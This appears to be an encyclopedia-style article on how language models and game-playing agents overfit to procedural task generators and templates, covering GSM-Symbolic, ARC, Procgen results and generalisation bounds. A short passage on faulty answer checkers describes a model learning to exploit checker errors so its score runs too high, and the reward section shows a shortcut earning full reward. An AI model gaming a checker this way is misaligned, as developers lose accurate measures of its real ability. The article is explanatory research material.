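# Overfitting of language models to procedural task generators and templates

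## How task generators and templates work

A procedural task generator is a program that writes questions. It picks values at random, puts them into a prepared text, and either works out the correct answer or checks a proposed one. Researchers use these programs to test and train language models because, unlike human writers, the programs don't run out of questions.

All those questions come from the same program, though, so they share sentences, ranges of numbers and often a method of solution. A model trained on them may learn these regularities and very little of the arithmetic or logic that the questions were supposed to teach. Testing the model on new questions from the same program won't reveal this, because they have the same regularities. A model overfits when it fits its particular training data at the expense of whatever the data stood for. Task generators make an unusual kind of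 overfitting possible, in which the model fits the program that produced the data.

### The parts of a generator

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built 400 task generators for training language models, and they define each one as a triple, E = (I, P, R). I is the input template, a fixed text with slots in it. P is a sampler, which draws the values p that go into the slots. R is a verifier, a program that takes a model's output and returns a number, the reward. Each draw of p gives one concrete task, or instance: the filled-in text I_p together with its matching check R_p. (Zeng and colleagues call the triple an "environment" and keep "problem generator" for the sampler. "Task generator" is the handier name for all three parts together.)

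In a sorting task, the sampler draws a list of numbers, the template inserts them into an instruction to sort them in ascending order, and the verifier runs an ordinary sorting program on the list and compares its output with the model's answer.

A verifier can sometimes check an answer without solving the task. To make a Sudoku, the sampler can fill a grid correctly and then blank out some cells. The verifier only has to check that the rows, columns and boxes of a proposed solution obey the rules, which is far easier than finding a solution, and it can accept any valid grid if there are several. Similarly, a program can create an integration problem by generating a function f and differentiating it. The task is to find a function with that derivative, and the program already has one answer, f, without integrating anything.

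Most generators also have a difficulty setting. In *RLVE* this is a whole number d, and a higher d makes the sampler draw a longer list to sort, for example, or a bigger expression to integrate. Zeng and colleagues tried to ensure that anyone who can solve the harder instances can also solve the easier ones, as a person who can sort eleven numbers can sort ten. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 generators, separates difficulty from structural settings, such as the depth of a proof, which change the sort of problem, and stylistic settings, such as the names of variables, which change only the presentation. The paper reports a 71.9% drop from easy to hard settings on the library's code tasks for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, so a score on generated tasks means little without the settings that produced them.

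A computer's "random" choices normally come from a calculation that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed with the same settings always gives the same instance, so a developer can easily keep training and testing separate, for example by training on seeds 1 to 10,000 and testing on higher ones. In a video game with generated levels, each seed corresponds to one level.

### One template, worked through

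*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) released GSM8K (for "Grade School Math"), a set of about 8,500 word problems written by people, with roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps, mostly addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one. GSM8K became a popular benchmark for language models, and their scores have since come close to the maximum. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, already described a score of 93.5% as close to saturation.

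*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2025) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. In one of the original questions, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62. The solver has to work out how many balls came in the tube. Sophie already had 48 toys, so the answer is 14.

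Mirzadeh and colleagues turned this problem into a template by replacing Sophie, the nephew and the numbers with slots and specifying what may go in each. The table gives their rules and two sets of values that satisfy them.

| Slot | What may fill it | Maria's version | Joan's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | a list of first names | Maria | Joan |
| family | nephew, cousin or brother | cousin | brother |
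| x (building blocks) | 5 to 99 | 47 | 12 |
| y (stuffed animals) | 5 to 99 | 22 | 90 |
| z (stacking rings) | 5 to 99 | 63 | 8 |
| total | 100 to 499 | 252 | 297 |
| ans (bouncy balls) | 85 to 199 | 120 | 187 |

There is one further condition: x + y + z + ans = total. In shortened wording, the two instances are these:

- Maria has 47 building blocks, 22 stuffed animals and 63 stacking rings for her cousin. She buys a tube of bouncy balls and now has 252 toys. How many balls were in the tube?
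- Joan has 12 building blocks, 90 stuffed animals and 8 stacking rings for her brother. She buys a tube of bouncy balls and now has 297 toys. How many balls were in the tube?

For Maria, 47 + 22 + 63 = 132, and 252 − 132 = 120. For Joan, 12 + 90 + 8 = 110, and 297 − 110 = 187. The steps are the same because the template also includes the worked solution, with the same slots. Every instance has the answer total − (x + y + z), so someone could ignore the words, subtract the first three numbers from the fourth, and always get the right answer.

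The condition keeps each question consistent with its answer. Here it also guarantees a whole-number answer, because the problem only adds and subtracts whole numbers. Division can produce a fraction. In another GSM8K problem, Beth bakes 96 cookies for 16 people, who get six each. If a template changed 16 to 17, each person would get about 5.6 cookies. The template therefore has to require that the number of people divides the number of cookies. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention divisibility as a common condition in their set.

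Templates can easily contain subtle errors, so the team ran automated checks. These confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template, and that those values met its conditions and gave the original answer. The team also read ten random instances from each template. After testing the models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

In the published illustration, Sophie's numbers satisfy the equation, but her total of 62 toys is below the smallest total the printed ranges allow (100), and her answer of 14 bouncy balls is below the smallest answer (85). The template therefore cannot produce the question it came from. Every instance has a larger total and a larger answer than the original, which matters when comparing scores on the two.

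### Many instances, few kinds of task

The toy template can generate about 296 million instances, not counting variations in the name. The variables x, y and z have 95 possible values each, and the answer has 115, which gives 95 × 95 × 95 × 115, or 98,598,125 combinations of numbers. Every combination is valid because the total, which is the sum of these four numbers, can only fall between 100 and 496, within its permitted range. The three choices of relative then triple the count.

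This is a very large number of questions, but in a natural sense they are all the same task. Someone who has solved ten of them would gain nothing from the rest except practice at adding and subtracting.

For GSM8K, by contrast, Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that share a linguistic template or differ only in superficial details, a fault they found in many other datasets, including one with 100,000 problems. They wanted each problem to be relatively unique so that test results would better predict success on new problems. The main GSM-Symbolic test has 5,000 questions, 50 from each of its 100 templates, which is almost four times the 1,319 that Mirzadeh and colleagues count in the GSM8K test set. Its questions are much less varied, though, and generating more from the same templates would not change that.

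The two quantities are sometimes closer. A generator that makes up random functions to integrate will produce functions that need different techniques, and two Sudoku grids can require quite different chains of deduction under the same rules. A generator can vary only what its author left to the sampler. If the sampler controls only names and numbers, as in the toy problem, the author has to write more templates to add variety.

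Difficulty settings raise the same issue. A longer list to sort is a new value in an old slot, but Mirzadeh and colleagues made their word problems harder by adding clauses. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes, which comes to $31. A harder version lowers the rate again, to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. An even harder version also takes 25% off any bill above $10, which brings it to $18. Each added clause changes the method of solution, so these are new templates, even though the text looks like the old one with a sentence attached.

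### Generators as tests

A fixed set of test questions becomes less reliable over time because copies can end up in the text that developers use to train models, a problem researchers call contamination. This may well have happened to GSM8K, which has been public since 2021. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, and researchers can't detect this from the score alone.

A generator offers a way round this, because the tester can draw new questions on the day of the test. Stojanovski and colleagues claim that their library "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two instances are identical. This is slightly too strong for a template with finite ranges. If all 296 million versions of the toy problem were equally likely, a batch of 10,000 would contain at least one repeat about 16% of the time. Still, a model is very unlikely to have seen the exact question before and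 so to be recalling its answer, though it may be familiar with the template.

Generators have a further advantage for testers. A single test set gives a single score, and it is hard to know how much of that score is luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 different sets of 100 questions from the same templates, so each model received 50 scores and they could see the spread. (Most models also did worse on average than on the original questions, and the reasons for that are disputed.)

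These tests usually include worked examples in the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a model often does better on a maths problem if the prompt first shows it a few other problems solved step by step. In one of their examples, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A prompt in the older style gives only the answer, 11, while theirs explains that two cans of three make six balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. In their illustration, the model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. It answers 27 after the older prompt and 9, which is correct, after the worked one, even though its parameters are the same in both cases. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples for GSM8K, and the standard GSM-Symbolic test also puts eight worked GSM8K problems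 before each question.

### Generators as training

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward based on how well it did. Training then adjusts the model slightly to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. For language models, the reward often comes from a second model trained to predict what people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3*, which introduced the term, gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

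DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give a plain account of how this works on a large scale. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A program scores them, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward r_i with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

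If all 16 attempts at a question succeed, or all 16 fail, the model has no difference between them to learn from. A difficulty setting helps avoid such questions, which is one reason it is useful in training. Zeng and colleagues raise each generator's difficulty whenever the model gets at least 90% of that generator's hardest current instances right.

The other reason to use generators is that training needs a lot of problems. DeepSeek-AI's run used 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, which is 332,800 questions with some repeats. A developer who had only the GSM8K training set would have to go through it more than 40 times. Collecting more problems is expensive. Zeng and colleagues cite a cost of roughly $138,000 for DeepMath-103K, a dataset built for this kind of training, which also took roughly 127,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. A generator, once written, can supply an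 unlimited number of checked problems. Even so, Zeng and colleagues, who wrote 400 generators, found that training on more of them helped with generators the model had never practised on.

An answer-checking reward usually depends only on the final answer, not on the steps that led to it. This may be tolerable on varied problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K answers from one model and found sound reasoning in all but two, so a right answer was decent evidence of a right method. It is much weaker evidence on a single template. A model that had learned only to subtract the first three numbers from the fourth would get full reward on all 296 million instances of the toy template.

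## What it means to overfit to a generator

A model that can only subtract the first three numbers from the fourth will solve the toy problem but get almost any other word problem wrong. To detect this, a tester has to ask questions that differ more and more from the practised ones and see where accuracy falls.

### Three gaps

Imagine a generator with 120 templates for word problems. A developer trains a model on 100 of them and keeps 20 back. The model then takes four tests: questions it practised on, fresh instances of the 100 practised templates, instances of the 20 unseen templates, and problems by a teacher who has never come across the generator. The teacher's problems test the same skill and are equally hard. Here are some invented results:

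| Test | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Practised instances | 98% | |
| Fresh instances of practised templates | 97% | 1 point (instance gap) |
| Unseen templates of the same generator | 90% | 7 points (template gap) |
| Equally hard problems from an independent source | 62% | 28 points (generator gap) |

A large instance gap means the model has overfit in the usual sense, by memorising particular questions. A template gap appears when the model has learned something that holds only for its training templates, such as which number to subtract from which.

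The generator gap comes from whatever all 120 templates have in common and the teacher's problems lack. Perhaps the author always gave the numbers in the order the solver needs them, or never included an unnecessary number. A model that relies on these habits will do well on all 120 templates and badly elsewhere. If training on the generator's problems produced this gap, the model has overfitted to the generator.

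The three gaps add up to 36 points. A developer who took the normal precaution of testing on fresh instances would see only 1 of them.

Language models usually store what they learn from practice tasks in their parameters, where it is hard to inspect, but sometimes they write it down in plain language. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) examines "skills", written instructions that a language model develops through practice and consults later. Some overfitted skills contained column names and an output file from the practice tasks, and one rule required every run to create a summary file. Such instructions could help on the practice tasks but interfere with work on a new spreadsheet.

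The template gap predates current language models. In text-to-SQL, a program translates an English question into a query in the database language SQL. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) describes a simple system that picks a query template from its training set and fills the slots with words from the question. It can answer new questions that need a familiar template. But it can't write a query with a new structure, so it fails on every question that needs an unseen template, and its template gap equals its score on familiar templates.

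The size of a template gap depends on what counts as a new template. Suppose one query looks up films from 1994 and another looks up cars with 4 doors. If only the values 1994 and 4 are slots, the queries have different templates. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also treats the names of tables and columns as slots, so the two queries share one template. This makes the test stricter, because an unseen template must then have a new structure.

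*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on a benchmark of small puzzle games, gives a more general criterion. Two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Maria's and Joan's toy problems are too similar by this criterion, because one subtraction program solves both and is half as long as two copies of it.

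### What more practice can guarantee

A standard result in statistics shows why more instances close the instance gap. Let H be a finite list of possible models, fixed in advance, and let |H| be its length. The developer draws m training questions independently from the generator and picks a model h from the list. R̂(h) is the model's error rate on those m questions, and R(h) is its error rate over everything the generator can produce. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

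R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) use in their lecture notes. For one fixed model, the probability that the two error rates differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The probability that this happens to at least one model on the list is at most |H| × 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root.

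With a million possible models, 10,000 questions and δ = 5%, the square root is about 3 percentage points. With a million questions, it is 0.3 points.

The bound is too loose to be useful for real language models. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so it would need about 5.5 billion questions before the bound ruled anything out. In practice, large models do far better than the bound guarantees. Still, the bound tightens as the number of questions, m, grows, and a generator lets the developer make m as large as available compute allows.

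For the template gap, each template counts as one observation, so m = 100 if the 100 practised templates are a random selection from a much larger stock. With the same million models, the square root is about 30 points, and it stays there even if the developer draws a million instances from every template.

The generator gap is outside this theorem altogether, because R(h) is an average over the generator's own questions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for a model that trains on one source of data, S, and then faces another, T. Leaving out sampling error, it is

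ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of model h on S and T. λ is the lowest sum of these two error rates that any single model in H can achieve. If λ is large, no model in H is good at both.

The term ½d(S, T) is the largest difference, for any pair of models in H, between how often the two give different answers on S and how often they do so on T.

The proof is short. Let h* be the model that achieves λ.

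1. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on T.
2. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on S.
3. On S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound. (Ben-David and colleagues state it for yes/no classification, but these steps work equally well for problems with one exact answer.)

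In the toy problem, let h be the model that subtracts the first three numbers from the fourth, and let h* be one that reads the problem and solves it correctly. Then λ is zero, because h* is always right. The two models always agree on the toy template but disagree on nearly every one of the teacher's problems, so ½d is close to 1. The bound therefore allows an error rate of almost 100% on the teacher's problems for both models, even though h* makes no mistakes. When d is large, a model could fail on the new problems, but we have to test it to find out whether it does.

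Drawing more instances doesn't reduce d or λ, because neither depends on the number drawn. In Tian's (2024) lecture slides on a closely related bound, the number of training examples appears only in the term labeled "cost of learning from samples". The other terms include "covariate shift", meaning that the two sources contain different questions, and "posterior drift", meaning that the same question has different correct answers in the two sources. Correct arithmetic has no posterior drift, so the problem there is covariate shift. To reduce it, the developer has to change the generator, for example by adding templates that look more like the teacher's problems.

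In the invented example, the error rate rises from 10% on unseen templates to 38% on the teacher's problems, so ½d + λ must be at least 0.28.

### Other reasons why a score falls

Overfitting to a generator is different from contamination, where the test problems themselves were in the training data. New numbers stop a model from simply recalling answers, but they don't remove overfitting to a generator. For example, the original answer of 14 bouncy balls is wrong for Maria, who bought 120, so recalling it doesn't help. Contamination can also hide overfitting to a generator. If the teacher's problems were in the training data, the model might score 85% on them instead of 62%, and the generator gap would look much smaller than it is.

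Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) use "contamination" more broadly. In *ARC Prize 2025*, they describe "new forms of benchmark contamination" that arise because a model's reasoning depends on how well its training covered the subject. This kind of contamination is closer to overfitting to a generator than to recalling answers.

**Difficulty.** If the teacher's problems are harder, a model that has never seen the generator will also do worse on them, so it is often hard to tell overfitting from added difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are intentionally different in kind, and they are also significantly harder for both people and AI systems. A drop in score from the public to the private games could come from either difference.

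Comparison with a model that was never trained on the generator would help estimate the effect of difficulty. If that model scored 10 points lower on the teacher's problems than on the generator's unseen templates, difficulty would probably account for about 10 of the 28 points.

A score on a finite test depends partly on luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 independent questions are enough to estimate a fixed model's accuracy to within about 14 points with 95% confidence, and 1,000 questions to within about 4. This bound overstates the error when accuracy is close to 100%, but even then, with 1,000 questions in each test, a 1-point instance gap could easily be luck, while a 28-point gap is too large to be.

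The model's randomness adds to this, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on different attempts. *PotARCin* (2026) uses generators to draw new instances of ARC tasks, puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Some tasks appeared solved on a small sample of instances, but with more samples, accuracy on a selection of these tasks averaged 70%. Some drop was to be expected, since tasks that appear solved will include some lucky successes. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the model's randomness from the effect of changing the instance.

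**A faulty answer checker.** In text-to-SQL, a common check runs the model's query on a database and compares the result with that of the correct query. The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) explains that a query with the wrong meaning can pass this check. For example, if the question asks for large cities in Texas and every large city in the database is in Texas, a query that ignores the state returns the right list.

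A model may learn to exploit such errors, and its score will be too high even on the practised tasks. This differs from overfitting to a generator, where the model's answers to the generator's tasks are correct. A tester can distinguish the two by marking the same answers again with a better checker. In the Texas example, that means running the query on a second database that includes a large city in another state.

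### Some hard cases

Suppose someone wants a model to add two whole numbers of up to five digits, and nothing else. A generator can produce all 10 billion pairs of numbers, so no independent source could supply a sum it lacks. The model can't overfit to this generator in any sense that matters, even if it memorises every answer. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created ARC, accepts optimising for a single purpose if the measure of success captures exactly what one wants. He wouldn't call the result generalisation, though. In his view, even a sorting program proved correct doesn't "generalize" to new lists, because nothing about them is uncertain.

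A generator has to cover the whole skill and also draw each kind of task often enough. If an addition generator picks numbers uniformly from 0 to 99,999, 90% of them have five digits, and only one pair in a million has both numbers below 100. A model could get all of those small sums wrong, including everyday ones like 7 + 8, and still score 99.9999%.

A tester can partly get around this by searching for failures instead of drawing questions at random. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) does this with image tasks. It treats a generator as a function from a list of numbers between 0 and 1 to an image and its correct label, and searches for the inputs that a model handles worst. A similar search could reach any five-digit addition problem, but only those word problems that the generator can produce.

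A different difficulty arises when a model works out the generator's rules and uses them. Many Sudoku setters guarantee that a puzzle has exactly one solution, and experienced players use this to rule out digits. If a 5 in some cell would leave two ways to complete the grid, the 5 must be wrong. A model could learn the same trick from a generator with the same guarantee, and its reasoning would be valid and its answers correct.

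Whether this is overfitting depends on the target skill. If the skill is solving puzzles with one solution, other setters' puzzles will have the same guarantee, so there will be no generator gap. If the skill includes solving puzzles with several acceptable solutions, the model may reject valid digits.

Sometimes the generator's rules conflict with ordinary usage. A logic generator might count every statement that doesn't follow from the given facts as false. If the only fact is that Anna is tall, then "Anna is kind" is false by this rule, but most people would say that there is no way to know. This is posterior drift, since the same question has different correct answers under the generator's rule and in ordinary usage. A developer can avoid the conflict by stating the rule in the question.

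Finally, a model may learn a procedure that is correct only within the sampled range. Suppose a generator asks whether a number between 2 and 120 is prime. Apart from 2, 3, 5 and 7, a number in this range is prime exactly when none of those four divides it. A model that applies this rule will answer all the generator's questions correctly, but it will also call 121 prime, although 121 = 11 × 11. Between 121 and 999, it will wrongly call 63 numbers prime, about 7% of the numbers in that range.

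If the target skill includes three-digit numbers, this is overfitting to the generator, even though the model uses no superficial cue and its method is a correct part of the full method. Larger numbers are generally harder to test, but difficulty doesn't explain why the model always gets 119 (7 × 17) right and 143 (11 × 13) wrong, since 143 isn't much harder.

### Chollet's argument against generated tests

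*On the Measure of Intelligence* introduced ARC as a test of how well people or machines handle unfamiliar problems. People wrote most of its 1,000 tasks by hand, and Chollet had two reasons to distrust generated tasks.

A fixed "master" program that generates a test's tasks is presumably simple, because the test's developer had to write it. Chollet argues that reverse-engineering this program "would be sufficient to fully solve all tasks", without the broad abilities that the test is supposed to measure. The program also limits how diverse and complex the tasks can be.

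The other reason is that a developer doesn't have to understand the program, because a very crude system can do well with unlimited training data. Chollet's example is a system that stores situations and the right responses in a table, then responds to each new situation by looking up the most similar one. Given enough examples, he claims, this would solve any video game. He also complains that anyone with the level generator for CoinRun, a platform game, can produce as much training data as they like. He thinks an ideal benchmark would avoid tasks for which people can generate new data at will.

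The table works much better for a task like a video game, where two similar situations often call for the same move, than for the toy problem. There, one more building block means one fewer bouncy ball, so the answer to the most similar stored question is usually wrong. To do well on the toy problem, the table would have to contain nearly all 98.6 million combinations of numbers. A model that has practised on far fewer and gets new ones right must have learned some rule, though it may be only the subtraction trick.

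The best objection to the reverse-engineering argument is that knowing how a program makes problems may not help anyone solve them. A few lines of code can choose two 300-digit primes, multiply them, and output the product as a problem whose answer is the original pair. Anyone can read the code, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes with an ordinary computer. Computer scientists call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The blog post *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) describes "Pessiland", an imaginary world without one-way functions, where people can easily create hard problems but not hard problems to which they know the answer. Modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist in the real world, but nobody has proved it.

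The integration generator is a less exotic example. Reversing it requires integration, the skill the test is meant to measure. Knowing the program still helps a little because it shows which functions are likely to come up.

This refutes the claim that reverse-engineering is always sufficient, but much of Chollet's argument still holds. In an ARC task, the solver has to discover a hidden rule. If a generator chose from 50 rules, someone who knew the list could try each one on the example grids and keep whichever fitted. Factoring problems would resist this attack, but they would all be the same kind of problem, and Chollet wanted to measure the ability to deal with many kinds. His objection also applies only to static programs. He suggests instead a "teacher" program that keeps learning, invents new tasks to suit its students, and draws on a source of complexity outside itself, such as the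 real world.

In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that benchmarks based purely on procedural generation are not conducive to progress towards agents that can cope with new situations without further training.

Writing tasks by hand is only a partial defence, because other people can write generators for them later. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024) provides a generator for each of ARC's 400 training tasks. These generators don't reveal the rules of the hidden test tasks, but developers can also generate new tasks that resemble the benchmark as a whole. Chollet and colleagues report that the winning team in the 2025 ARC competition made heavy use of synthetic data and scored 24% on private, human-made tasks from the benchmark's second version. The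 team also trained its model further during the test, so synthetic data alone doesn't explain the score.

*ARC-AGI-3* goes further and suggests that leading models have, deliberately or not, had this sort of dense practice on the first two versions of ARC. Its evidence is thin. ARC's files store colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. The model had evidently seen ARC data, but the format has been public since 2019, and a model could learn the colour code without practising on generated puzzles.

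The paper calls training on generated lookalikes "domain-specific overfitting". For someone who only wants ARC puzzles solved, it would be ordinary learning. But the ARC Prize Foundation wants to measure how systems handle problems they weren't prepared for, so its official leaderboard focuses on systems that weren't specially prepared for the benchmark.

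## Procgen: how many levels an agent must see

Outsiders can only guess how many ARC-like puzzles a commercial model was trained on. Researchers who train a small neural network from scratch on one video game choose the number of training levels themselves, so they can raise it and measure how performance on new levels changes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a collection of 16 simple games that is the standard tool for these experiments. Each game is a task generator that builds a level from a seed, which fixes the layout, the positions of objects and the artwork. In Maze, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze that ranges from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks that protect a gem. In Ninja, the player jumps between narrow ledges and avoids bombs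 to reach a mushroom.

At each step, the agent, or learning program, receives only a 64 × 64 pixel image and picks one of 15 actions. It starts with no information about the game. The usual training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected.

In hard mode, an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. In easy mode, which needs about an eighth of the computing, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The test draws levels from everything the generator can produce, so the training levels make up a negligible part of it. Researchers in this field call the difference between training and test scores the generalization gap, which is an instance gap. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses this protocol, with seeds 0 to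 199 for training and seeds from 200 onwards for testing.

### Scores as the number of levels grows

The method comes from an earlier study of a single game, CoinRun, which later became one of Procgen's 16 games. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels and others on a new level every time. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The team tested a simple network with three convolutional layers (Nature-CNN) and a deeper one (IMPALA-CNN), and ran each experiment five times with different training levels. The table gives the average percentage of levels that the agents solved.

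| Training levels | Nature-CNN, practised levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, practised levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
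| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all the levels they had practised on but only two thirds of new ones. Agents with unlimited levels played about 2 million different ones in the same amount of practice, so an agent with 100 levels must have played each one roughly 20,000 times.

The number of levels needed to close the gap between scores on training levels and new ones depends on the network and the game. With 4,000 levels, the gap was about 2 points for IMPALA-CNN and 12 for Nature-CNN. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the squares around it and has to remember where it has been, agents trained on 1,000 levels scored 92% on those mazes and 68% on new ones. The gap was still 12 points with 16,000 levels, and it took 64,000 to bring it below 1 point.

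Cobbe and colleagues later repeated the experiment on all 16 Procgen games and found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every one. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) compared the curves for two of these games, Ninja and Climber, with their own results from MiniGrid, a set of simple tasks on a grid. In MiniGrid, 1,000 levels were enough, which they attribute to MiniGrid's smaller variety. That is plausible, but they trained the MiniGrid agents by a different method, which may explain part of the difference.

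Practising on more levels can also raise an agent's score on the practised levels, which is unusual in machine learning. CoinRun-Platforms is a harder variant of CoinRun with coins scattered around the level, and a nearly perfect player averages about 20 points. Agents that practised on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 levels, the scores were 10.4 and 8.9, and with unlimited levels they were 16.0 and 15.9.

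Both Procgen papers attribute the eventual rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels in a large set, which works as a curriculum. The earlier dip may mean that the agent could not memorise all 1,600 levels but needed more of them to learn the game properly.

The most extreme overfitting came from an experiment with levels in a fixed order. The agent always started on the same level and moved to the next if it succeeded. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, though they rarely got past the twentieth. Shuffling the levels revealed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

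### Larger networks and better training

Larger networks overfit less in these games, even though they can represent more models. IMPALA-CNN beat the simpler network on new CoinRun levels at every training-set size except 100 levels, where they were about equal. An even larger version, with more layers and twice as many channels per layer, did better, but further increases in size brought smaller gains.

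The Procgen experiments tested versions of IMPALA-CNN with 2 and 4 times as many channels, which gives them about 4 and 16 times as many parameters. The larger networks learned faster and, after training on 500 levels, did better on new ones. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

Extra parameters only help in the right part of the network, though. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) gave agents higher-resolution images of the same Procgen levels. In the usual IMPALA network, one layer grows with the square of the image's width, and most of the added parameters end up there. A modified network called Impoola averages over the image before that layer, so the layer's size stays constant. Impoola scored 28% higher than IMPALA when each had its best settings, with the largest gains in games where the player has to spot small or distant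 objects. Some of what looks like poor generalisation in Procgen may therefore be due to low image resolution.

Researchers have also narrowed the gap without adding levels. On 500 CoinRun levels, standard remedies such as penalising large parameters and masking random patches of the picture helped, and replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, chose which training levels to replay based on how much the agent could still learn from them. This significantly reduced the gap in 7 of the 16 games, and in 10 when he also altered the pictures.

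Methods like these can also overfit, because a researcher who spends months adjusting one to the same 16 games may end up with a method that works only on those games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes how the NeurIPS 2020 Procgen competition guarded against this with four new games (Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone) that the entrants never saw. Entrants submitted training code instead of trained agents, and the organisers ran the code on each game separately.

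The final round had two tracks, both limited to 8 million steps. One allowed only 200 training levels per game, and the other allowed any number. A score of 0 is roughly what an agent can get without seeing the screen, and 1 is roughly the maximum.

| Entry | Unlimited levels | 200 levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI (first in both tracks) | 0.768 | 0.608 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.734 | 0.445 |
| MSRL | 0.670 | 0.529 |
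| Organisers' PPO baseline | 0.370 | 0.200 |

Schapke came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200. MSRL came seventh with unlimited levels and second with 200, using ordinary PPO with carefully chosen settings and a penalty on large parameters. Teams could submit different code to the two tracks, so the comparison isn't exact, but learning quickly from unlimited new levels evidently differs from learning well from 200.

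The four new games tested the training methods, not the agents. The code trained a fresh agent on Caterpillar, for example, before testing it on that game, so no agent had to play a game it hadn't practised. The new games also made up only a fifth of the final score, so a method that failed on all four could in principle still have scored 0.8.

### Small gaps that mean little

An agent that plays badly on both training and test levels has no generalization gap. Cobbe and colleagues note that this explains some of the smaller gaps in Procgen, and *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also warns against judging a method by its gap alone.

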